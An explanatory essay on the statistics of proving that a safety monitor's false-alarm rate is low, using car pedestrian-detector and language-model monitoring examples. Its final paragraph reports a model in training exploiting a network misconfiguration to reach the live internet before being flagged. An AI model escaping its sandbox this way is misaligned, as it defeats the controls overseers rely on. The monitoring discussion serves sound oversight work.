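# Can a finite number of trials show that a safety monitor is reliable in normal conditions?

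## What is tested when a safety monitor is tried in normal conditions?

A safety monitor observes another system while it runs and raises an alarm when it classifies that system as failing or unsafe. Engineers add one when they cannot rule out failures in advance. This is usually the case with machine learning, because nobody can list every image a car's camera will capture or every request a chatbot will receive. The alarm triggers a protective step, such as braking or calling a human operator. If nothing was wrong, the alarm is a false alarm (or false positive), and the protective step interrupts a system that was working properly.

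Developers want to know how often a monitor raises false alarms in nominal conditions, the ordinary situations for which they designed the system. They commonly run the monitor through a modest number of these situations and count the false alarms. If there are none or almost none, they often conclude that the monitor is reliable in normal use. How much this count can prove depends partly on statistics, but first on what the developers counted and who decided that nothing was wrong.

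### Monitors for cars and for language models

The idea of a safety monitor comes from dependability engineering, the study of how systems can keep operating safely when parts of them fail. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classes safety monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms. A monitor detects the consequences of a fault, ideally early enough for the rest of the system to react, but does not prevent the fault itself.

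In a car, a safety monitor may check the software that finds pedestrians in the camera image. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, point out that engineers have no valid alternative to complex machine learning for this task, and that such software can locate some of the people in an image and miss others. The monitor checks the software's output for signs of error, such as a pedestrian who disappears from one frame to the next while still close to the car. If the monitor raises an alarm, the car may stop, switch to a second detector, or slow down and alert the driver.

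A safety monitor for a language model reads text. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes one that reviews the reasoning and actions of an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. The monitor can stop the conversation when it finds a possible problem, such as in how the agent handles sensitive data. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company uses this kind of monitoring whenever its released model GPT-6 Astra uses tools. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler design in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. At each step, a second model scores how probable it is that the output so far is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more unsafe output but also causes more false alarms.

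### The four outcomes of a trial

A trial is anything testers score once as alarm or no alarm, such as a whole drive, a conversation or a single video frame. Each trial has four possible outcomes, because something was wrong or was not, and the monitor raised an alarm or did not.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Something was wrong** | Detection (true positive) | Missed failure (false negative) |
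| **Nothing was wrong** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct silence (true negative) |

The false-positive rate is the probability of a false alarm in a trial in which nothing is wrong. Testers estimate it from the bottom row alone:

false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)

The detection rate is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, and it comes from the top row alone:

detections ÷ (detections + missed failures)

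No trial counts toward both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. Schirmer and colleagues, for example, compute the first over safe sequences of text and the second, which they call power, over unsafe ones. A test in which nothing goes wrong therefore cannot measure detection, and a monitor with its alarm disconnected would get a perfect score on it.

Some published figures use a different denominator, and readers have to convert them. Dario and colleagues tested monitors for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and they divide every count by the total number of images. The software made an error in about 20% of their 2,212 test images. Three monitors working together wrongly rejected 31% of all images, but the software had got only about 80% of the images right, so the false-positive rate was about 39%. The same monitors correctly rejected 9.7% of all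 images, which is 48% of the errors. Dario and colleagues call this test set nominal, although it includes images from outside the conditions the system was designed for, so two teams that both report "nominal" tests may not have tested the same thing.

### A pedestrian detector in a simulator

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) report a small experiment and infer from its trials that a safety monitor is reliable in normal conditions. Their method, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), generates monitors from written safety rules. It addresses what they call silent failures, in which an AI component gives a wrong output with high confidence and no error message.

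The experiment took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. The simulated car had a forward-facing camera and YOLOv4, a neural network that marks the objects in an image and gives each a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Yang and Wang wrote one safety rule for the detector in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities may change over time. The rule covers any object that the detector has classified as a pedestrian within a cone reaching 30 metres ahead of the car. While the object stays in the cone, the detector must detect it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames. If a pedestrian is in the cone for 50 frames, the detector can fall short of that confidence in at most five of them.

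Yang and Wang generated the monitor, a small C++ program, from the formal version of the rule. It checks the detector's output frame by frame, without examining the inside of the neural network, and signals when the output breaks the rule. Running the monitor took less than 0.1% of the processor time that the detector needed.

Yang and Wang then ran 200 scenarios. A program generated the 100 nominal ones, which were common driving situations with clear visibility, normal traffic and pedestrians on varied paths. Yang and Wang built the 100 challenging ones to exploit known weaknesses of neural networks. They varied the rain and fog, lowered the sun until it produced severe glare, and partly hid pedestrians behind street furniture.

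In the nominal scenarios, the detector performed with what Yang and Wang call 99% reliability, and the monitor raised no false alarms. In the challenging scenarios, the detector failed in 31 of the 100 runs. The monitor flagged 29 of those failures, a detection rate of 93.5%, though this rate is uncertain because there were so few failures. In one flagged run, low sun saturated the camera for about a second and a half, and the detector missed a clearly present pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. In another, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian on the pavement, and the confidence score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames before it recovered. In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently mislabelled a pedestrian, for example as a "statue".

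Sorted into the four outcomes, the published results leave several cells empty.

| Scenarios | Detections | Missed failures | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nominal | Not reported | Not reported | 0 | 99 or 100 |
| 100 challenging | 29 | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |

The lower row has a gap because Yang and Wang give a false-alarm count only for the nominal set, not for the 69 challenging runs in which the detector did not fail. The monitor could have raised false alarms in those runs too, and they were probably a better test of this than runs on a clear day.

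Yang and Wang use that count to compute a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a probability based on a count of independent trials, and obtain [0, 0.036]. If the true false-positive rate were above the upper end, 100 trials without an alarm would be very improbable. They conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3.6%, and they call this "strong statistical evidence of the monitor's reliability in nominal conditions". The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear whether the result measures anything of interest, because of how they identified a failure.

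### Who decides that nothing was wrong?

To call an alarm false, a tester needs a separate verdict on whether anything was wrong in that trial. Yang and Wang measured the detector's reliability by logging every instance in which its output broke the temporal-logic rule, but the monitor checks the same output against the same rule.

If the log shows that the output satisfied the rule throughout a run, a correctly coded monitor stays silent, because it raises an alarm only when the output breaks the rule. A false alarm could arise only if two evaluations of the rule disagreed, for example because of a programming error or a lost frame. To that extent, zero false alarms in 100 runs follows from correct code and is not a statistical finding about driving. Correct code would also give zero in a million runs. The natural way to establish that the code is correct is to compare it with a second implementation,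 and Yang and Wang did cross-check the monitor's output against an offline evaluation of the rule.

However, the rule cannot have been the only standard for failure, because a correct monitor would then have flagged all 31 failures in the log. The rule applies only to objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians, so it never covers a person labelled "statue". Some other source must have established that a pedestrian was there in those two runs. The simulator could have supplied that information, and the extra rule that Yang and Wang propose as a remedy does refer to the object's true identity. They do not explain how the two standards fitted together. If the simulator's record also decided which nominal runs were free of faults, false alarms were possible after all, and their absence is some evidence that the monitor is reliable. For example, if the detector had mistaken a signpost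 for a pedestrian, with a confidence fluctuating around 0.7, the output would have broken the rule and the monitor would have raised an alarm, although the detector had not missed a pedestrian.

Yang and Wang also use "false alarm" in another sense. While designing the rule, they sorted its breaches into true hazards and shortcomings of the specification, using the engineers' judgement of the situation as the reference, and treated the shortcomings as false alarms. They adjusted the thresholds and time windows on both nominal and difficult data until such alarms became rare, and they credit this tuning for the zero in the nominal set. A rule that is too strict produces many false alarms in this sense, but none if the rule itself is the reference. Yang and Wang count the alarm for the pedestrian behind the mailbox as a detection, because three weak frames could matter if the car were deciding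 on a turn at that moment. A safety assessor who asked whether anyone was in danger might have called the same alarm false.

The reference also determines how many runs count towards the false-alarm rate. If "99% reliability" means that the detector broke the rule in one nominal run, then nothing was wrong in the other 99, and the result is 0 false alarms in 99 runs. This raises the upper limit only slightly, from 3.62% to 3.66%. The remaining run would be the only real failure in the nominal set, and Yang and Wang do not report whether the monitor detected or missed it. They also do not define "99% reliability", which could instead refer to a share of frames.

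Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias, which arises when the test under study is part of the standard that decides who is ill. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it inflates estimates of both sensitivity (the detection rate) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). The problem was severe in the review *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, because the appearance of the tongue was, or may have been, among the criteria for the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. The reviewers concluded that the accuracy figures might be inflated to an unknown degree, and that no statistical adjustment could make the test and the standard independent. More trials would not have helped either, because a larger sample only narrows the interval around the same wrong quantity.

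An independent reference removes the circularity, but the evaluators must still choose what counts as an error. In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues judged the software against the true position of the runway. They counted a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by at least 0.7, measured as the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Most applications use 0.5. At that threshold, an image with an overlap of 0.6 would no longer count as an error, so an alarm on it would be a false alarm instead of a correct one, even though the monitor had not changed. Guerin and colleagues found in three applications that such choices alter how good a monitor appears to be. They add that some errors are more hazardous than others. For example, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement may be in no danger of hitting anyone.

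Monitors for language models are usually tested against labels that a person or another model has attached to pieces of text. For mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues used a second language model to compare answers with the known solutions. For conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful output, they used ratings of whether the attack had succeeded. The mathematical labels are fairly reliable, but harm is harder to judge. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) checked a subset of their monitor's errors by hand. One apparent false alarm was the prompt "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", which was labelled "safe" in the test data. They concluded that the monitor's true false-positive rate was lower than the benchmark scores indicate.

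That may well be right, but they inspected only cases in which the monitor and the label disagreed. Correcting those labels can remove false alarms from the count but never add any. The data also contained harmless prompts labelled "unsafe", such as a question about how to "wipe out the competition". When the monitor flagged one of these, the benchmark counted a correct detection, and reviewing only the disagreements would leave that error uncorrected.

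Even a very low false-positive rate can depend on how the responses are labelled. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives average false-positive rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for a monitor that checked two language models' responses to mathematics problems, programming exercises and other everyday requests. Nobody had checked all of this material for safety, so the report calls the rates apparent and notes that they may be slightly too high. At one alarm in 10,000 responses, a few unsafe responses could account for all the alarms. In deployment, nothing is labelled at first. OpenAI states that a flag from its monitor means only that the agent's actions need review, not that the agent did anything wrong.

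### What "reliable" can mean

Even once the reference is settled, "reliability in nominal conditions" can mean different things, which require different evidence. The most modest claim is that the false-positive rate is below a stated number. For Yang and Wang, that number is 3.6%, in scenarios of the kind their program generates. Counting trials can directly support such a claim if the trials are independent and the reference is not the monitor's own rule.

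A developer may instead mean that the rate is low enough for the use. A limit of 3.6% allows for one false alarm in every 28 drives. Few people would object if the alarm only adds a line to a log file. But the same limit could rule the monitor out if the alarm makes the car brake suddenly on a clear highway, which is Yang and Wang's example of a hazardous false alarm. The developer cannot decide this from the trials alone, because someone has to set the acceptable rate on other grounds.

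Calling a monitor reliable can also be a prediction that the rate will stay low in deployment, on real streets and with real cameras. Yang and Wang acknowledge that the realism of the simulator, the coverage of the scenarios and the choice of thresholds limit how far their results extend. Guerin and colleagues are stricter and hold that an evaluation applies only to the model and operating conditions tested, with no guarantee of similar performance elsewhere. On that view, replacing YOLOv4 with a newer detector would require new trials, even if the monitor and the streets stayed the same.

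## What does a run of trials without a false alarm prove?

Yang and Wang derived their limit of 3.6% from 100 normal runs without a false alarm. The calculation assumes that every trial has the same probability of a false alarm and that the trials are independent. In real tests, trials are often not independent.

### From a clean count to an upper limit

If a monitor's true false-positive rate is p, the probability that it raises no alarm in one normal trial is 1 − p. For two independent trials the probability is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for n independent trials it is (1 − p)^n.

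For a monitor with a rate of 5%, the chance of 100 silent trials is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. Testers who see a clean run can therefore rule out that rate with little risk of error. For a monitor with a rate of 1% the chance is 37%, so a clean run does not rule out 1%. The upper limit is the rate at which the chance of a clean run equals the risk of error that the testers accept. If they accept 5%, they solve:

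(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/100) = 0.9705

p = 0.0295

If a monitor raises no false alarms in 100 independent trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is at most 2.95%. This limit is called a one-sided upper confidence bound, and for n trials and an accepted error α (here 5%), it equals 1 − α^(1/n). If the true rate were above 2.95%, 100 trials would pass without a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

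Yang and Wang's figure is higher because they computed a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% risk of error equally between a true rate above the interval and a true rate below it. The upper end is therefore the rate p at which (1 − p)^100 = 0.025, or 3.62%. After a run without a false alarm, the lower end is zero and no rate can be below it, so the 2.5% allotted to that side goes unused.

The one-sided bound suits a claim that the rate is "no higher than" some number. Yang and Wang make such a claim but take the number from the two-sided interval. They could have claimed 2.95% with 95% confidence, or 3.62% with 97.5% confidence. Their mistake is harmless because it makes the monitor look slightly worse than the one-sided bound would. However, testers should choose between the two methods before they run the trials. If they report the one-sided bound after a run without a false alarm and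 the two-sided interval after any other result, they will be wrong 5.8% of the time for a monitor with a true rate of 3%.

Some other common methods give poor or different results when the count is zero. Many textbooks begin with the observed rate plus or minus a margin of error. *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (2020) points out that both ends of this interval are zero when no events are observed. By that method, 100 trials without a false alarm would seem to prove that the monitor never raises one. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, has an upper end of 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84) at 95% confidence, or 3.70% for 100 trials.

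With any of these methods, as with the false-positive rate itself, n must include only the trials in which the error could have occurred. *Bounded Loops* (2026) applies the Wilson formula to a checker that wrongly accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged test cases, and gives a limit of 1.8%. An outside reviewer found that an earlier version had mistakenly used all 271 cases, including 62 undamaged ones that the checker could not wrongly accept, which gave a limit of 1.4%.

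### The rule of three

Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same limit without a calculator, so 100 clean trials give a limit of 3%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic scale that explains why this works. The paper studies tests in which an AI agent attempts the stages of a dangerous task and fails every time. Each trial without a success adds −ln(1 − p) to the evidence against a success rate of p. For small rates this is almost exactly p, so n such trials add about n × p. Reaching 95% confidence requires a total of −ln(0.05), or 2.996. Rounding this to 3 and dividing by n gives the limit of 3/n.

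James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" widely known in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples, also discussed in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002), concerns a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent described 167 patients, none of whom had such a reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. The report was no evidence that the new agent was safer, because even with the old agent, a group of 167 patients would have no serious reactions 78% of the time.

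In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to readers of articles in which surgeons claimed zero deaths or complications from the new keyhole operations. They limited it to series of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%, while at 10 patients they are 30% and 25.9%. The rule always gives a higher figure than the exact bound, but the difference no longer matters beyond a few hundred trials. For example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 attempts to translate plain English into an engineering language, and for that many trials the rule and the exact bound both give about 0.5%.

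The upper limit is the highest rate that the data do not exclude, not the most plausible rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, argue that people who must decide between two procedures also need a best estimate. The observed rate is zero, which doesn't help, so they propose 2/(5n), where n is the number of trials. This approximates the estimate that minimizes the largest expected error. For 100 trials without a false alarm, it gives 0.4%, about a seventh of the upper limit.

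Quigley and colleagues also warn that combining several upper limits makes the result increasingly pessimistic. Suppose a car has ten safety monitors, and each has passed its own 100 trials without a false alarm. Ten limits of 2.95% add up to almost 30%, but all ten monitors are unlikely to be at their limits. Combining the trials instead of the limits gives a better answer. If the ten false-alarm rates added up to more than 3%, the chance that all 1,000 trials were clean would be below 5%. The limit for the ten monitors together is therefore about 3%, the same as for one monitor alone.

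### How many trials a lower limit needs

Testers can also choose the limit first and then calculate how many trials they need. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below p, they need at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) trials without a false alarm. Each false alarm raises the number of trials required.

| To show a rate below | Trials with no false alarm | Trials with one | Trials with two |
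|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

A limit ten times lower requires ten times as many trials, which is a practical obstacle for anyone who tests on real roads or pays people to judge every trial. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same figure of 2,995 for software that reads financial documents and must make fewer than one critical error in 1,000 fields.

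Testers must decide in advance how many false alarms they will allow. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one false alarm, and continue to 473, hoping for no more. A monitor with a true rate of exactly 1% now has two chances to pass. It has a 5% chance of getting through the first 299 trials without a false alarm. It also has a 2.6% chance of raising one false alarm in the first 299 trials and none in the next 174. The risk of error is therefore 7.6%, although the testers would report 5%.

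A plan that allows no false alarms needs the fewest trials, but it also rejects many good monitors. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a process with a true rate of 0.5% would get through 299 trials without an event 22% of the time. A monitor with half the permitted rate would therefore fail the test nearly four times out of five. With 628 trials and up to two false alarms allowed, the same monitor would pass 39% of the time, and still larger tests would improve its chances further.

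### How often a poor monitor passes

The formula (1 − p)^n also gives the chance that a monitor with a known rate will pass a clean test by luck.

| True false-positive rate | Chance of no false alarm in 100 trials | Chance of none in 299 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 22% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.6% | Practically zero |

If Yang and Wang's monitor raised a false alarm in 1% of normal drives, it would still have had a better than one-in-three chance of raising none in 100 drives. At a rate of 3%, a run with no false alarms would have been unlikely. The result is therefore good evidence against rates of 3% or more, but it does little to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

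Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this calculation for tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output from a language model, and calls the result the probability of false certification. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful response 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. On the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined, which has 2,100 items, the probability is 12%. At a true rate of 1%, seven of the eight sets are large enough to keep the probability below 5%.

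The 59% is the chance that a model with a rate of 0.1% passes, but the name "false certification" can mislead readers into thinking it is the chance that a model which has passed has a rate of 0.1%. People can misread the 95% in a confidence bound in the same way.

### What "95% confident" means

After 100 trials without a false alarm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate is 2.95%. The 95% describes the method. Across many tests, at most 5% would produce a limit below the true rate. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 2.95%, because the calculation assumes a rate and works out the probability of the data, not the probability of the rate itself.

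An invented example shows how much the two statements can differ. A company develops 1,000 monitors, of which 990 are poor, with a true false-alarm rate of 5%, and 10 are good, with a rate of 0.1%. It gives each one 100 normal trials. About six of the poor monitors and nine of the good ones pass without a false alarm. The company computes an upper limit of 2.95% for each of these 15 monitors, which is too low for the six poor ones, or about 39% of those that passed. With the same test and formula, if half of the 1,000 monitors had been good, the limit would have been too low for fewer than 1% of those that passed.

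The misreading persists despite decades of warnings. Hanley (2026), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print*, returns to the subject 43 years after the rule of three and finds that users still commonly misinterpret confidence intervals. He partly blames intervals written as "estimate plus or minus margin", which he thinks encourage lazy thinking. He wants teachers to ask which true values might have produced the data. For a clean test, a reader can do this by reading down a column of the table above to see where the chance becomes too small to believe.

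### What it takes to give the rate a probability

To calculate the probability that the rate is below 2.95%, testers need a prior, which is how probable each possible rate was before the test. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally probable. With a uniform prior, the probability that the rate exceeds u after n clean trials is (1 − u)^(n+1).

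This is the formula for the chance of a clean run with one more trial. For n = 100, the rate is below 2.92% with a probability of 95%, which is almost the same as the one-sided bound. Anyone who accepts the uniform prior can read the 95% confidence bound as a 95% probability that the rate is below it and be very nearly right. With the same prior, the probability of a false alarm in the next trial is 1/(n + 2), or about 1%.

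Few people would accept that prior for a real monitor. Winkler and colleagues point out that it gives half of the probability to rates above 50%. For a monitor that engineers have tuned for months, that would mean a 50% chance that it raises a false alarm in most normal drives. Statisticians have proposed other priors meant to contain little or no information. The choice among them usually matters little when the data include a fair number of events, but it matters a lot after a clean run. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates close to 0 and close to 100%, gives a 95% limit of about 1.9% for 100 clean trials. More extreme priors of the same shape can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues obtained limits from almost zero to 1.8% with priors that were all meant to be neutral.

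They conclude that the analyst should state what people knew beforehand. For the new contrast agent, they set the expected risk equal to the old agent's and assumed a 95% chance that the new risk was less than five times as high. With this prior, the same data from 167 patients gave a limit of 0.11% instead of 1.8%, and most of that difference came from the prior.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, defend the uniform prior over other supposedly neutral priors, partly because it leads to sensible predictions. *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (2024), by the same three statisticians, addresses the problem that a uniform prior gives zero probability to a false-alarm rate of exactly zero, and no number of clean trials can change that. Yet a false alarm may be impossible, for instance if the monitor and the testers apply the same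 rule and the code is correct. Harold Jeffreys saw more than a century ago that such cases may need a prior that gives a rate of exactly zero its own share of probability. If that share is one half and the rest is spread uniformly, 100 clean trials raise the probability that the rate is exactly zero from 50% to 99%.

The objection to the uniform prior is sound if the aim is to describe what someone believes. But a developer who chooses the prior has a large influence on the result and an interest in a favourable one. An outside assessor therefore has good reason to ask for the confidence bound first, and then for evidence supporting the prior behind any lower figure.

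Winkler and colleagues do not think the higher figure is always the safe choice, however. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder she tested positive for affects about one baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate were at the rule-of-three limit of 3/13,000, about 58 healthy babies would test positive for every one who had the disorder, and Casey's chance of having it would be less than 2%. If the rate were zero, as observed, her chance would be 100%. Using a prior based on expert advice, they estimated the probability of a false positive at 1 in 14,000 and Casey's chance of having the disorder at 5.3%.

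The upper limit looked cautious but made the danger to the child seem smaller. The same could happen when a monitor with a clean record raises its first alarm. An operator who assumes the highest false-positive rate that the data allow will be too ready to dismiss the alarm.

### What to expect from the next hundred trials

Developers usually want to know how the monitor will behave in future, and here a clean record is weaker evidence than many people expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that had run for some time without failing. They assumed that failures occur at random at a constant rate, and that before the test all values of this rate were equally plausible. If the program has already run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing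 is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 such hours is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 hours is 10%.

The result for separate trials is almost identical. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next m trials will all be clean after n clean ones is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). After 100 trials without a false alarm, the probability that the next 100 will all be clean is 101/201, just over 50%. For the next 1,000, it is 9%.

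People also misapply the rule of three to such predictions. Since the limit on the rate is 3/n, they take three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of events in the next n trials. Tuyl and colleagues explain that the rule limits only the average number over many repetitions, which a single repetition may exceed. With a uniform prior and a large n, the chance of no event in the next n trials is about 1/2, of exactly one 1/4, of two 1/8 and of three 1/16. The chance of at most three events is therefore just under 94%. Including four raises it to 97%, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "rule of four" for predictions.

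Littlewood and Strigini admit that their prior is unrealistic. They chose it because a more usual way of expressing ignorance gives probabilities that do not add up to one when there have been no failures. So they also asked what an engineer would have to believe before testing to reach a much stronger conclusion. In their example, a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the engineers have tested it for 1,000 hours without a failure. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the program a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test, so the 1,000 hours add only four percentage points.

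The gap is smaller for a single monitor with modest requirements, but the calculation works the same way. A developer who predicts 10,000 more clean drives after seeing 100 is basing that prediction almost entirely on something other than those 100.

The prediction also depends on how single trials combine in use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a dangerous four-stage task in which an AI agent has failed all ten trials at each stage. They want to show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results are enough to show this for up to 169 attempts by their main method. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they are enough for only 10. False alarms are simpler because each one counts by itself. A rate at the limit of 2.95% would mean about 30 false alarms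 in 1,000 normal drives.

### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

People with different priors can still agree on how much a test result should change their opinions. They can use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Each person multiplies their prior odds between the two hypotheses by this ratio to get their new odds.

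Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to measure the strength of the evidence from a clean safety test. In one calculation, a model gives a harmful response to either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and a test of 520 prompts finds none. The ratio is (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)^520, or 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally probable would now put the probability of the higher one at 44% instead of 50%, so the test does little to distinguish between two such low rates.

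The ratio depends heavily on which rates are compared. A run of 100 clean trials is 0.60 times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 0.5%, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 38%. For 5% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.01, which lowers the probability from 50% to 1%. Kaur's choice of two rates that differ only by a factor of two makes the test look especially weak. A clean run is the strongest evidence against a rate p when the alternative is a perfect monitor, which always passes, so the ratio is (1 − p)^n. For Kaur's 520 prompts and a rate of 0.1%, that ratio is still 0.59.

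The same method works when there are false alarms. In a comparison of 1% with 0.5%, each false alarm doubles the odds of the higher rate, and each clean trial lowers them by about half a percent, so it takes 138 clean trials to cancel out one false alarm. In a long test, even a result with one false alarm can be evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate should have produced several. Kaur correctly states that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result from 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful response, but one harmful response in 520 is also evidence for the lower rate in that comparison.

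Kaur bases the strength of evidence a tester should demand on how bad each of two mistakes would be. If accepting a model with the higher event rate would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and both rates seem equally likely at first, the result must shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 100. This takes 915 trials without an event if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

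With these numbers of trials, a clean result would be convincing, but even an acceptable monitor may be unlikely to produce one. A monitor with an acceptable false alarm rate of 0.5% would complete 915 trials without a false alarm only about 1% of the time. Testers who need evidence this strong should plan for more trials and expect some false alarms.

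## How low does the false-positive rate need to be?

Yang and Wang used 100 clean drives to put an upper limit of 3.6% on their monitor's false-positive rate. To judge whether the monitor is good enough, an operator also has to know how many drives it will run on, how serious the consequences of a false alarm are, and how often the pedestrian detector fails.

### From a rate to a number of alarms

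The expected number of false alarms is the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of normal trials. At 3.6% per drive, a commuter who drives twice a day would have one false alarm about every two weeks, and a fleet that makes 200,000 drives a day would have about 7,200 daily. Yang and Wang write that the nominal scenarios confirmed that the monitor "does not impede nominal operations". If every alarm stopped the car, 7,200 needless stops a day would impede operations, and 100 drives without a false alarm are too few to rule out a number not far below that.

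The true number of false alarms may also be far lower. Quigley and colleagues' method gives a best estimate of 0.4% for the false-positive rate, which would mean 800 false alarms a day. If the true rate were 0.01%, there would be 20 a day.

Operators can also work backward from the number of events they could accept to the rate they need. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains a well-known aviation target this way. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures, those that would prevent a safe flight and landing, to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of an aircraft type. If a type has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about 10 million hours. If engineers find ten possible catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft, so each may occur only about once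 in a billion hours.

If the fleet's operator could tolerate one needless stop a day, the same division gives a maximum false-positive rate of 5 in a million drives. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, testers would need about 600,000 drives without a false alarm, 6,000 times as many as Yang and Wang ran.

A false-alarm rate per video frame can look far better than the same performance stated per drive. If a monitor makes k independent checks, each with a false-alarm probability of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A monitor that checks ten frames a second makes 36,000 checks in an hour. If it raised a false alarm on one normal frame in a million, the chance of at least one in an hour's drive would be 3.5%, almost exactly the limit in the pedestrian experiment. Neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms tend to come in clusters and somewhat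 fewer drives would be affected.

### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm causes the least trouble when it only adds a case to a reviewer's queue. If each takes one minute to review, 7,200 false alarms take 120 hours, a day's work for 15 people. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would be 200, which one person could review in a morning.

The queue can be much longer for language models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) mentions an investigation by the AI company Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts of AI activity. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce 481,000 false alarms. Reviewing these at one minute each would take one person about four years of full-time work, and many transcripts take far longer to read.

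AI companies therefore run cheaper checks before human review. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's system begins with activation probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene. Google also uses probes to limit misuse of the public versions of its Gemini model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how these probes were developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

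Suppose a probe flags 2% of a million harmless sessions, or 20,000. A reviewer model dismisses 95% of these and passes on 1,000. An investigative agent dismisses 90% of the remainder, so 100 reach a person. The false-positive rate is 2% for the probe alone but 0.01% after all three layers, and a developer who publishes only one of these figures should say which it is. The layers also miss some real problems. If each layer recognises 95% of the real problems that reach it, the three together recognise only 86%.

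Fewer false alarms also let people respond faster to real ones. In September, a model that OpenAI was training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A team with hundreds of unread false alarms probably could not have started its review that quickly.

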